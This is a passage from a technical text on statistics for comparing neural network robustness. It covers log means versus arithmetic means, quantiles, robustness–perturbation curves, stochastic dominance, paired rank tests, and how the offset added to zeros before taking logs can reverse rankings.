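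A confidence interval over images describes one trained network. The random seed used in training can also change certified robustness a great deal, which is the subject of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). To compare training methods, a researcher needs to train several networks with each method, compute one log mean per network, and use the spread of those log means as the uncertainty.

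Readers can sometimes recover log statistics from a published mean and standard deviation. For lognormal data, the variance of the natural logs is ln(1 + SD²/mean²), and their mean is the log of the arithmetic mean minus half that variance. *Statistical Treatment of Looking-Time Data* uses this kind of conversion for 298 experimental conditions from the literature, whose standard deviations averaged 57% of their means. The conversion fails for widely spread data. A sample standard deviation is at most √n times the sample mean, so with 500 images the formula cannot give a log standard deviation above √(ln 501), or about 2.5, even if the true one is 3. Authors who want readers to have the log statistics therefore need to publish them.

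### Comparing two models on the same images

Two networks tested on the same images can be compared image by image. If aᵢ and bᵢ are their values on image i, the steps are:

1. Compute the log ratio dᵢ = log aᵢ − log bᵢ for each image.
2. Compute the mean d̄ and the standard deviation s_d of the log ratios.
3. Form the interval d̄ ± t·s_d/√n, where t comes from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and is about 1.96 for 500 images.
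4. Undo the logarithm at the centre and both ends.

The centre becomes the ratio of the two geometric means. Here is the calculation for a network before and after retraining, on four images.

| Image | Before | After | After divided by before | Base-10 log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.48 |
| 4 | 90 | 30 | 0.33 | −0.48 |

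The log ratios average −0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.084. With four images, the critical t value is 3.18, so the 95% interval runs from −0.62 to −0.35. On the original scale, retraining multiplied the geometric mean by 0.32, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.44. Treating the two columns as unrelated samples gives the same estimate but an interval from 0.00017 to about 640, because the differences between images are much larger than the effect of retraining.

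Real networks agree less closely about which images are difficult. For 12 MNIST networks, Bosman and colleagues found an average rank correlation between verified distances of 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, with test correlations for individual pairs ranging from 0.13 to 0.72. If two networks' logs both have standard deviation s and their correlation is ρ, the log ratios have standard deviation s√(2(1 − ρ)). A correlation of 0.4 between the logs therefore reduces the number of images needed for a given precision by 40% compared with no correlation. With s = 3 and 500 images, it narrows the 95% interval from a factor of 1.45 either way to 1.33.

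A comparison of two networks should average the logs of their per-image ratios, not the ratios themselves. If one network's value is ten times the other's on one image and a tenth of it on another, the average ratio is 5.05, and whichever network is in the numerator looks about five times as sensitive as the other. The average log ratio is zero, which corresponds to equal sensitivity.

Motulsky and colleagues recommend the paired t-test on logs for matched data. For unmatched groups, they recommend Welch's t-test on logs because it allows the groups to have different log standard deviations. *Statistical Methods for Quality Equivalence of Topical Products* describes a similar procedure for comparing ointments, in which a 90% interval for the difference in log means becomes an interval for the ratio of geometric means.

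Tests on logs can also detect differences that tests on raw values miss. In an example from Motulsky and colleagues, control and treated values come from lognormal distributions with geometric means of 100 and 400. A t-test on the raw values gives a difference of 282 with a 95% interval from −175 to 739, which includes zero. A t-test on the logs gives a ratio of 2.9 with an interval from 1.24 to 6.93, which excludes 1 and includes the true ratio of 4. *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* finds that the t-test on raw lognormal data usually has a false-alarm rate at or below the intended 5% but needs more data to detect a real difference.

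Skewed data alone do not guarantee this advantage. *A Practical Guide to Choosing Multiple-Comparison Tests for Efficacy Analysis* examined tumour volumes, which are strongly right-skewed. For one range of effect sizes, the standard test Tukey's HSD detected 62.2% of differences on the raw scale but only 44.9% after the transformation log(volume + 1). According to the paper, this happened because the logarithm compressed the large differences between groups more than the variation within them.

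### When the two averages disagree

The main objection to log means is that they can favour the network with the larger total sensitivity. To see when this happens, suppose the values are lognormal and their natural logs have mean μ and standard deviation σ. For μ = 0, the arithmetic mean is exp(σ²/2), as in the earlier lognormal example. Any other μ multiplies every value by e^μ, so

arithmetic mean = exp(μ + σ²/2),

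while the geometric mean is exp(μ). Now take two models and a measure for which lower is better, such as the gradient norm.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of natural logs, μ | −2 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of natural logs, σ | 3 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0.14 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 12.2 | 1.65 |
| Images above 10 | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Images above 100 | 1.4% | 0.0002% |

A is about seven times more robust than B by the geometric mean but about seven times less robust by the arithmetic mean. A has lower values than B at every percentile up to the 84th and higher values beyond it, and its few very sensitive images contribute more to its total than all its other images combined.

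For lognormal data, arithmetic means and log means rank two models in opposite orders when the model with the lower log mean has the larger log variance and half the difference in log variances exceeds the gap in log means. Here half the difference is (9 − 1)/2 = 4 and the gap is 2, so the order reverses. If the log standard deviations are equal, the order cannot reverse, because the arithmetic means have the same ratio as the geometric means. Anyone ranking models by log means should therefore also check the log standard deviations.

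Bacchetti's *Logarithmic Transformation* gives a medical example of each kind. The total cost of treating N patients is N times the arithmetic mean, so a hospital that took logs would understate the importance of its most expensive patients. But for counts of CD4 immune cells in people with HIV, a rise from 10 to 110 matters far more than a rise from 700 to 800. Taking logs makes the first difference 18 times larger than the second, which better reflects their relative importance. Bacchetti concludes that the choice should depend mainly on what is meaningful about the quantity, and only secondarily on making the data look normal.

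The expected number of failures is a total, so the arithmetic mean is the right summary for it. The geometric mean better describes a typical image, or the factor by which retraining changes sensitivity.

The choice also determines what a significance test can show. A t-test on logs tests whether two log means, and therefore the geometric means, are equal. When the logs are symmetric, it also tests whether the medians are equal, which is how *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* uses it. It does not test whether the arithmetic means are equal. With 500 independent images for each model, the log means of A and B are 14 standard errors apart, so the test will almost certainly find A lower, although A's arithmetic mean is seven times B's. If A's log mean were 0, the same as B's, there would be no difference for the test to detect, although the arithmetic means would be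 90 for A and 1.65 for B.

### Estimating the arithmetic mean from the logs

Someone who wants the arithmetic mean can still estimate it from the logs with the lognormal formula. For A and B, the log of the ratio of arithmetic means is (−2 − 0) + (9 − 1)/2 = 2, so A's mean is e², or 7.4, times B's. With 500 images per model, the standard error of this log ratio is about 0.32, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 4 to 14. The raw averages are too noisy to establish this ratio, because A's alone has a standard error of about 49.

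The gain depends on the lognormal shape continuing into the upper tail. Suppose the measure has a ceiling of 10, so every larger value becomes 10. This changes the values of 7.6% of A's images and 1.1% of B's. The true arithmetic means become 1.47 for A and 1.60 for B, so A is now slightly better. But the mean and standard deviation of A's logs only move to −2.1 and 2.8, and the formula still gives an estimate of 6.2 for A's arithmetic mean. The estimate for B is 1.63, so the formula puts the models in the wrong order. A histogram of the logs would show this pile-up at the ceiling, but a tail that thins out gradually is harder to spot.

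The formula can also help interpret published averages. For lognormal data, the harmonic mean is exp(μ − σ²/2), so the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the arithmetic and harmonic means. The arithmetic mean times the mean reciprocal is exp(σ²). If the Fisher norms that Zhang and colleagues averaged are lognormal, the standard deviations of their natural logs range from about 1.6 for DenseNet121 to 3.0 for VGG16. The geometric means would be 0.079 for ResNet18 and 0.089 for ViT-B-16, slightly favouring ResNet18. That gap is too small to trust because, with 500 images, the standard error of either geometric mean would be about 9% even if the researchers had computed it directly.

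### Checking whether the logs are symmetric

The ratio of geometric means requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and with several hundred images the t interval around it is usually accurate even if the logs are not normally distributed. Treating the geometric mean as the median, however, requires the logs to be symmetric. One check is to compare the geometric mean with the median. Another is to divide the 90th percentile by the median and the median by the 10th percentile, which gives two equal ratios if the logs are symmetric. If the 10th percentile is 0.001, the median 0.1 and the 90th percentile 1, the ratios are 10 and 100, so the logs extend further towards small values. A plot of the sorted logs against the values expected from a normal distribution shows where the logs depart from normality.

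Formal tests of normality are less useful. In simulations by Motulsky and colleagues, nearly half of the samples of ten values from a clearly skewed lognormal distribution passed such a test. With thousands of images, a test may reject normality for the logs because of a departure too small to matter. Motulsky and colleagues advise researchers to choose the scale based on the nature of the variable and to use it for all similar experiments.

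They also give a formula for how much better a normal distribution fits n values than a lognormal one:

[(geometric mean / arithmetic mean) × (log standard deviation / coefficient of variation)]ⁿ,

where the logs are natural and the coefficient of variation is the ordinary standard deviation divided by the mean. For the five values 0.0001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 1000 this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which overwhelmingly favours the lognormal. It shows only that the lognormal is better than the normal, and some other skewed distribution could fit better still.

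Bosman and colleagues tested directly whether adversarial distances are lognormal, using 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did not reject the lognormal shape for 11 of them. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because each network had at most 100 images per data set. The distances for most of the adversarially trained networks in the same study were not lognormal, so a comparison of standard and adversarial training may involve two quite different shapes.

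In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues use the lognormal finding to estimate a network's robustness on its most vulnerable images. Their measure is a low percentile, such as the 5th, of the distances for correctly classified images. If the natural logs of these distances are normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the 5th percentile is exp(m − 1.645s). With this formula, about 100 images were enough to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, compared with at least 200 without the lognormal assumption.

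The experiment covered only three networks, all trained on MNIST. Bosman and colleagues had rejected the lognormal shape for one of them, yet the estimates for that network were still consistent with those made without assuming lognormality. The method evidently works despite some departure from lognormality, but Kielhöfer and colleagues did not test it on adversarially trained networks, where larger departures are likely.

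### The Box–Cox transformation

When the logs are not symmetric, the Box–Cox transformation offers a family of alternatives:

y = (x^λ − 1)/λ if λ is not 0, and y = ln x if λ = 0.

Software can find the λ that makes the transformed values closest to normally distributed. Averaging those values and undoing the transformation gives the arithmetic mean for λ = 1, the geometric mean for λ = 0 and the harmonic mean for λ = −1. Intermediate values of λ give averages between these.

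This flexibility makes networks harder to compare. If the software chooses λ = 0.3 for one network and −0.1 for another, their transformed averages are on different scales. *Power transformation for enhancing responsiveness of quality of life questionnaire* handles this problem in comparisons of medical treatments by rescaling the transformed scores using the geometric mean of the observations. Using one λ for all networks is simpler, but a difference between transformed averages corresponds to a fixed ratio only if λ is zero.

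*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) uses Box–Cox for a different purpose, to estimate how often random noise causes a network to make a confident mistake on a single image. It perturbs many copies of the image and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class for each copy. If these scores are normally distributed, their mean and standard deviation give the probability of exceeding a threshold such as 60%, even when no copy in the sample exceeds it. The scores were normal for only 1,282 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, so for the others the method tries a Box–Cox transformation and tests for normality again.

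The method returns no result if the transformed scores also fail the test. It succeeded on 82% of runs in one experiment and about 90% in another. Like the lognormal formula for the mean, it uses the bulk of the data to estimate a tail that the sample may barely contain. The transformation affects only each image's estimate, and Levy and Katz then combine the images' probabilities with an arithmetic mean.

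## The case for quantiles, threshold curves and whole distributions

Models A and B in the previous section changed order with the choice of mean, which is a reason not to compare models by a single average. Quantiles avoid the choice between raw values and logs. Curves of the share of images beyond each threshold show when the choice of average can change the ranking.

### Quantiles on any scale

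The median has half of the images at or below it, the 10th percentile has a tenth, and so on. An increasing transformation h, such as the logarithm, keeps the images in the same order, because x ≤ t exactly when h(x) ≤ h(t). The image in the middle therefore stays in the middle, and

quantile of h(x) = h(quantile of x).

A network with a lower median gradient norm than another also has a lower median squared norm and a lower median log norm. Taking the reciprocal reverses the order of the images, so the 10th percentile becomes the 90th, but the same image stays in the middle. The mean Fisher norm and the mean of its reciprocal ranked ViT-B-16 and ResNet18 differently, while medians would have given the same ranking either way.

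Interpolation causes a small exception. With an even number of images, software usually averages the two middle values. If these are 0.01 and 1, the median is 0.505 when the raw values are averaged, but 0.1 when their logs are averaged and the result is converted back. With hundreds of images the two middle values are usually almost equal, so the effect matters mainly for quantiles in sparse tails.

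The rule also requires the same transformation for every image. Dividing each adversarial distance by the length of its own image can change which of two networks has the larger median, although it leaves the gap between their mean logs unchanged.

Quantiles can include values known only to lie beyond some limit. A failed attack can count as an infinite distance, and a failure probability too small for Webb and colleagues' method to estimate can count as the lowest value. If fewer than half of the images are affected, their exact values don't change the median.

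A confidence interval for the median needs no assumption about the tail either. The number of sampled images below the true median follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. With 500 images, the 95% interval therefore runs from about the 228th smallest value to the 273rd. When the data are lognormal, the median's standard error on the log scale is about 25% larger than the geometric mean's, so the median needs about 57% more images for the same precision.

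### Robust accuracy as one point on a curve

Robust accuracy at perturbation size ε is the share of images whose smallest adversarial distance d(xᵢ) exceeds ε:

ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(xᵢ) > ε) / n.

Scionis and colleagues call the plot of ρ(ε) against ε the robustness–perturbation curve. It equals one minus the empirical distribution function of the distances. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, had earlier proposed plotting the share of errors. They also defined a margin curve, which counts changes in the network's own answer. The margin curve starts at zero, while the error curve starts at the network's error rate on unperturbed images.

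Suppose network P has distances 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 2 on five images. The distance of 0 is for an image that P already misclassifies, so P's curve starts at 80%. It then drops by 20 percentage points at each of the other distances, reaching 0% at 2. Network Q has distances 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Perturbation size ε | Robust accuracy of P | Robust accuracy of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% |
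| 0.3 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.45 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The median is the threshold where the curve passes 50%, which is 0.5 for P and 0.4 for Q. The area under P's curve is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.70, which is also the mean of its five distances. Q's mean is 0.44. P has the larger mean and median, but Q has higher robust accuracy at every threshold below 0.4.

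Certified radii give certified accuracy curves in the same way. For gradient norms and other measures where small is good, the better network has the smaller share of images above the threshold.

### The dominance rule

Suppose larger values are better and network U's curve is nowhere below network V's. Then U scores at least as well as V on every summary that depends only on the list of values and never falls when one of them rises. Such summaries include the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, trimmed means, every quantile, and robust accuracy at every threshold. Standard deviations are excluded because they can fall when a value rises.

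The proof is short when both networks have n images. Let the sorted values be u₁ ≤ … ≤ uₙ and v₁ ≤ … ≤ vₙ, and suppose uₖ < vₖ for some k. At least k of U's values are then at or below the threshold uₖ, but at most k − 1 of V's are. U's curve would therefore be below V's at that threshold, which contradicts the assumption. So uₖ ≥ vₖ for every k. Replacing V's sorted values one by one with U's never lowers a value, so it never lowers the summary.

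If the curves cross, U has higher robust accuracy at one threshold and V at another. Robust accuracy at a given threshold is a permitted summary, so at least two permitted summaries give opposite rankings of U and V.

Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) defines it generally, saying that one distribution dominates another exactly when every bounded function that never decreases has at least as large an average under the first as under the second. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives an equivalent condition, that every quantile of the first is at least as large as the same quantile of the second.

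Two models' curves can cross even when the usual averages favour the same model. P and Q cross, for example, but the mean and median both favour P. Two lognormal distributions with different log standard deviations always cross once, because their log quantiles are straight lines, μ + σz, with different slopes. Models A and B cross at z = 1, the 84th percentile, which is low enough to reverse their ranking by arithmetic mean. If they crossed at z = 4 instead, a test set of 500 images would probably contain nothing beyond the crossing.

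### Crossing curves in real networks

In an early example, *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) introduced ABS, a classifier that learns a separate model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best explains the image. They compared Binary ABS, a version for black-and-white pixels, with an adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues. For each image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any of their attacks found.

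Madry's network had 88% robust accuracy and Binary ABS had 77% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3. But Binary ABS had the larger median distance, 0.44 compared with 0.34. Schott and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS. Madry and colleagues had optimised their network for a threshold of 0.3, and its accuracy fell from 88% to about 50% between 0.3 and 0.34.

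For Euclidean distances, the median and the accuracy at a threshold disagreed in the opposite direction. Madry's network had the slightly larger median (1.4 against 1.3), but Binary ABS had higher accuracy at the chosen threshold of 1.5 (39% against 35%).

Schott and colleagues recorded a distance of zero for images the network already misclassified and infinity for failed attacks, which makes weak attacks easy to spot. Under one simple gradient attack, the median Euclidean distance for Madry's network was infinite because the attack failed on at least half of the images. An attack that needs no gradients lowered the median to 1.4. Averaging over only the successful attacks would have hidden those failures, as it did for the Carlini–Wagner attack in Croce and Hein's comparison.

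More than one reversal can occur within the usual range of thresholds. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) tested five CIFAR-10 networks at three limits on how much any pixel could change. The table gives each network's robust accuracy, converted from the reported error rates.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
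|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a threshold of 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. Yet when Risse and colleagues surveyed 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, they found that 12 reported results at only one threshold.

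Reporting accuracy at more thresholds helps, but the ranking of two classifiers can still reverse at thresholds in between. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two disjoint sets of thresholds, there is a pair of classifiers such that one is better at every threshold in the first set and the other is better at every threshold in the second. They also found that two networks' curves changed slope near the perturbation size used in training. This could mean that training had pushed the decision boundary just past that threshold, which would raise the accuracy measured there. A curve can reveal this effect, which a single accuracy figure would hide.

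### The curves in *Adversarial Frontiers*

Scionis and colleagues built curves for 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images per network and four measures of perturbation size. They ran several attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, and kept the best result for each image. An algorithm chose which attacks to run and for how long, within a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network per image.

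They also ranked the networks at ten perturbation sizes with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For Euclidean perturbations, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the size changed. For perturbations limited by their largest pixel change, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places.

For example, the threshold curves for C19 and C9 cross. C19 was trained against perturbations with a cap on how much any pixel can change, and C9 against three kinds of perturbation. At the standard Euclidean threshold of 0.5, C19 has 70.3% robust accuracy and C9 has 58.9%. But C9 is more robust to larger perturbations, and the area under its curve is about 1.5% larger.

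Scionis and colleagues rank networks by the Defense Optimality Index, which divides this area by the area for an imaginary network that has, for each image, the largest distance found in any of the networks. The index is 60.4% for C9 and 59.5% for C19. It doesn't require choosing a threshold, but ranking by it is the same as ranking by arithmetic mean distance, because the area equals the mean distance and the divisor is the same for every network.

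The choice between raw values and logs also applies to the curve's horizontal axis. If the curve is plotted against the natural log of ε, starting from a small positive size ε₀, the area under it is the average of ln(d/ε₀), with distances below ε₀ counted as ε₀. The curve has the same height at each ε on either axis, but on the log axis the intervals from 0.01 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 1 are equally wide.

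None of this matters when one curve lies entirely below another. For the largest pixel change, C9's curve after 4,000 passes is already below that of another network, C6, after 12,000 passes. More attacks on C9 can only find shorter perturbations and lower its curve further, so a tester can reject C9 after a third of the full budget. The comparison still depends on the attacks used on C6, because a stronger attack might lower its curve too. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, which can overestimate the robustness of networks that obscure their gradients.

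### Objections to medians and curves

Medians remain common in papers on attacks. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports median perturbation sizes alongside accuracy, and *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the median in brackets after the average.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, use medians at two levels. They limit how much an attack may change any one colour value of a pixel, while keeping the same budget for the sum of all changes, and measure the effective support, roughly the number of colour values that share the perturbation. The limit raised the median effective support by between 31% and 1,032% in 18 combinations of attack, network and data set. The median of these increases is 177%, which Shirian and colleagues describe as nearly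 tripling. The arithmetic mean of the increases is 297%, or nearly quadrupling.

The results fall into two groups, which neither figure shows. All six increases for one attack, SLIDE, are below 100%, and the twelve for the other two attacks are all at least 137%. The median of 18 values is interpolated between the middle two, but the choice of scale hardly matters here, since the median growth factor is 2.77 on the raw scale and 2.76 on the log scale.

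A median also doesn't show how bad the worst 49% of images are. In Schott and colleagues' data, Madry's network and an ordinary network with black-and-white input both had a median distance of 0.34, but their robust accuracies at a distance of 0.3 were 88% and 64%. Network B, the hypothetical network that failed half the time on 1% of images, has a median failure probability of 10⁻¹², which leaves out almost all of its risk.

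Extreme percentiles cover the vulnerable images but need more data. With fewer than 299 images, even the largest value is not a valid 95% upper confidence limit for the 99th percentile. For the 99.9th percentile, the minimum is 2,995 images. The same minimums apply to lower confidence limits for the 1st and 0.1th percentiles of adversarial distances.

Curves preserve information, but when two curves cross, they don't show which network is better. Risse and colleagues accept that someone must then decide which perturbation sizes matter. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* describes a way to rank such curves, called almost stochastic order, which allows the winner to be worse at some quantiles as long as this violation of dominance is limited. The usual measure of the violation sums the squared gaps between the two networks' quantiles and takes the share of that sum from quantiles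 where the supposed winner is worse.

This measure again depends on the choice of scale. For models A and B, where low values are good, A almost dominates B on the log scale, with only 3.8% of the squared gap between their quantiles coming from quantiles where A is worse. On the raw scale, B almost dominates A, with less than a millionth of the squared gap coming from quantiles where B is worse. Taking logs doesn't change which model is lower at each quantile, but it does change the relative sizes of the gaps.

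### Rank tests on paired images

Separate curves for two networks also don't show which values come from the same image. If one network has the values 1, 2 and 3 on three images and another has 2, 3 and 1 on the same images, their curves are identical, although the second has the higher value on two of the three. A test on paired values uses the pairing.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice, takes the difference between the two networks on each image, ranks the differences by absolute value, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the differences are symmetric around zero, each rank is equally likely to belong to a positive or a negative difference, so an unusually small or large sum is evidence against symmetry.

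The ranks can depend on whether the differences are between raw values or logs. In the following example, lower gradient norms are better.

| Image | First network | Second network | Rank of raw difference | Rank of log difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
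| 7 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 100 | 70 | 8 | 2 |

The first network has the higher norm only on images 7 and 8. On the raw scale, the ranks of these two images add up to 15, close to the 18 expected if the networks were equally good, and the two-sided p-value is 0.74. On the log scale they add up to 3, and the p-value is 0.04. The difference across the eight pairs is therefore significant at the 5% level only on the log scale.

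*Kornbrot's Rank Difference Test* (Klamer, 2021) provides software for an alternative that avoids this problem. This test ranks all 16 values together and applies the signed-rank test to the paired ranks. Increasing transformations don't change those ranks, so the positive ranks in the example add up to 3 on either scale. The documentation includes a drug trial in which the ordinary signed-rank test gives different results for the time to complete a task and for the rate, while the rank difference test gives the same result for both.

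*The robusTest package* (2022) shows that the signed-rank test, which people often use to test whether the median difference is zero, is not correctly calibrated for this in general. When the differences are not symmetric, the result depends on whether the sum of two randomly chosen differences is more likely to be positive or negative. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, also warns that asymmetric differences make the test miscalibrated.

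Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, goes further and recommends abandoning the signed-rank test for comparing search systems. After reviewing 25 statistics textbooks, Urbano argues that researchers wrongly see it as the safe option for non-normal data. The t-test needs only the average difference to be roughly normal, which large samples usually ensure, but the signed-rank test assumes that the differences themselves are symmetric, and more data do not make skewed differences symmetric. If the differences are skewed but their mean is zero, the signed-rank test can report a difference in means far too often.

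Urbano's defence of the t-test applies better to log ratios than to raw gradient norms, whose average may be far from normally distributed even with hundreds of images. The sign test is another option if only the direction of each difference matters. It counts the images on which each network has the lower value, so applying any increasing transformation to the values leaves the result unchanged. In the example, the first network has the lower value on six of eight images, which gives a p-value of 0.29.

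## Zeros and the constant added before taking logs

Medians and sign tests treat a zero like any other value. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single zero sends a network's mean log to minus infinity and its geometric mean to zero. The usual fix is to add a small offset c to every value and average log(x + c). When one network has more zeros than another, which of them ranks first can depend on c.

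### Where zeros come from

Some zeros are exact. An image that the network already misclassifies has an adversarial distance of 0, and an image with no adversarial example among the allowed perturbations has a failure probability of 0. Zero is the worst possible distance but the best possible failure probability, so adding a smaller constant to images with zeros makes the network look less robust when the measure is distance and more robust when it is failure probability.

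Other zeros only mean that a sampler saw no failure. Webb and colleagues tested samplers on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of its 500 properties could be violated and 328 could not. Plain random sampling with 10 billion draws per property correctly returned zero for all 328, but it also returned zero for 8 of the 172. Zero failures in N independent draws gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/N, so each of these zeros only shows, with about 95% confidence, that the probability of failure is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Multi-level splitting found a violation for all 172.

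The same problem arises with language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often a model's top choice is a particular rare token, where the true probability is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that search over input text often find no input that produces the token, so they return an estimate of exactly zero.

Rounding is the third source of zeros. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, and adding less than half of that gap to 1 gives 1. Softmax computes the probability p of the top class as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin over all the other classes combined (with two classes, this is the ordinary logit margin). When m exceeds 24 ln 2 ≈ 16.6, e⁻ᵐ is below 2⁻²⁴, so the computed p is exactly 1 and 1 − p is exactly 0. If a program computes p accurately and rounds only at the end, this happens at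 a slightly larger margin, 25 ln 2 ≈ 17.3, because 32-bit numbers are twice as dense just below 1 as just above it.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this effect Softmax Collapse. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives thresholds for three number formats and a rewritten formula that never adds e⁻ᵐ directly to 1. The last column below gives each threshold as a probability.

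| Computation | Margin at which precision runs out | Value of 1 − p at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 32-bit, rewritten formula | about 88 | about 10⁻³⁸ |

For example, if the logits are 9, −9 and −9 and the first class is correct, the true cross-entropy loss is 3 × 10⁻⁸, but standard software returns 0.

The effect on a robustness measure depends on the code. With two classes, the Fisher norm contains the factor p(1 − p). Sengupta and Anastasio (2026) write this factor as p₁p₂ in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*. If a program computes p₂ as 1 − p₁, the norm becomes zero at a margin of about 17. If it takes p₂ directly from softmax, the norm stays positive up to a margin of about 88. The same network on the same images can therefore have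 many zeros in one implementation and none in another. The reciprocals that Zhang and colleagues average would be infinite in the first implementation.

Past the threshold, standard code sets the loss and its derivative with respect to the correct class's logit to zero, but keeps the derivatives with respect to the other logits. The gradient with respect to the image is then missing a term, so its norm is usually wrong but not zero.

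### An offset that reverses a ranking

Suppose lower values are better. Model A has 0 on 20% of images and 0.1 on the rest, while model B has 0.001 on every image. The table shows the mean of log₁₀(x + c) for different values of the constant c.

| Offset c | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.0004 | B |
| 10⁻² | −1.2 | −2.0 | B |
| 10⁻⁶ | −2.0 | −3.0 | B |
| 10⁻⁹ | −2.6 | −3.0 | B |
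| 10⁻¹¹ | −3.0 | −3.0 | tie |
| 10⁻¹² | −3.2 | −3.0 | A |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | −3.8 | −3.0 | A |

The choice of c determines how many orders of magnitude a zero counts for, which can change which model looks better. At c = 10⁻⁶, B appears ten times better, and at c = 10⁻¹², A appears 1.6 times better. Model A is two orders of magnitude worse than B on 80% of images, which worsens its average by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 orders of magnitude. To make up for this, its zeros on the other 20% must count as 1.6/0.2 = 8 orders of magnitude better than B's 0.001, which happens at c = 10⁻¹¹.

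The general rule follows from splitting the average. Let π be a model's share of zeros and M the mean log of its positive values. If c is much smaller than every positive value, adding it hardly changes them, and

mean of log(x + c) ≈ π log c + (1 − π)M.

The difference between the two models is then

D(c) ≈ (π_A − π_B) log c + (1 − π_A)M_A − (1 − π_B)M_B.

Only the first term depends on c. Dividing the offset by k changes it by

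D(c/k) − D(c) ≈ −(π_A − π_B) log k.

In the example, going from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² divides the offset by a million, so the difference changes by −0.2 × 6 = −1.2, from +1.0 to −0.2. Setting D(c) to zero gives the offset at which the models tie:

log c = [(1 − π_B)M_B − (1 − π_A)M_A] / (π_A − π_B) = (−3.0 + 0.8)/0.2 = −11.

If both models have the same share of zeros, the offset c cancels when they are compared. If the shares differ by one percentage point, a millionfold change in c shifts the comparison by only 0.06 in log₁₀ units, a factor of 1.15. For adversarial distances, the share of zeros is the error rate on unperturbed images. If two networks have error rates of 5% and 10%, reducing c from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles the apparent robustness of the more accurate network relative to the other.

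The offset also makes the comparison depend on units. Rescaling pixels to the range 0 to 255 makes gradient norms 255 times smaller, so keeping the same c is equivalent to multiplying it by 255 in the old units. If the values in the example are gradient norms, this shifts the comparison by 0.2 × 2.41 = 0.48 in favour of B. Fisher norms shrink by a factor of 255², so the shift would be 0.96.

### Offsets that are too large, and clipping

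A large constant c avoids giving zeros an enormous weight, but it hides differences among small values. When x is much smaller than c, log(x + c) is close to log c. With c = 0.01, the values 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ become −2.000 and −1.996, although they differ by a factor of 100.

Adding a constant c before taking logs can reverse a ranking even if there are no zeros. Suppose one network has the value 10⁻⁶ on half its images and 1 on the other half, and another has 0.01 on every image. Their log means are −3 and −2, so the first is better. With c = 0.01 they become −1.0 and −1.7, and the second is better. As c grows further, log(x + c) becomes almost a straight line over the range of the data, so the ranking approaches that of the arithmetic means. If the networks have different numbers of zeros, a small enough c makes the ranking depend only on which has more.

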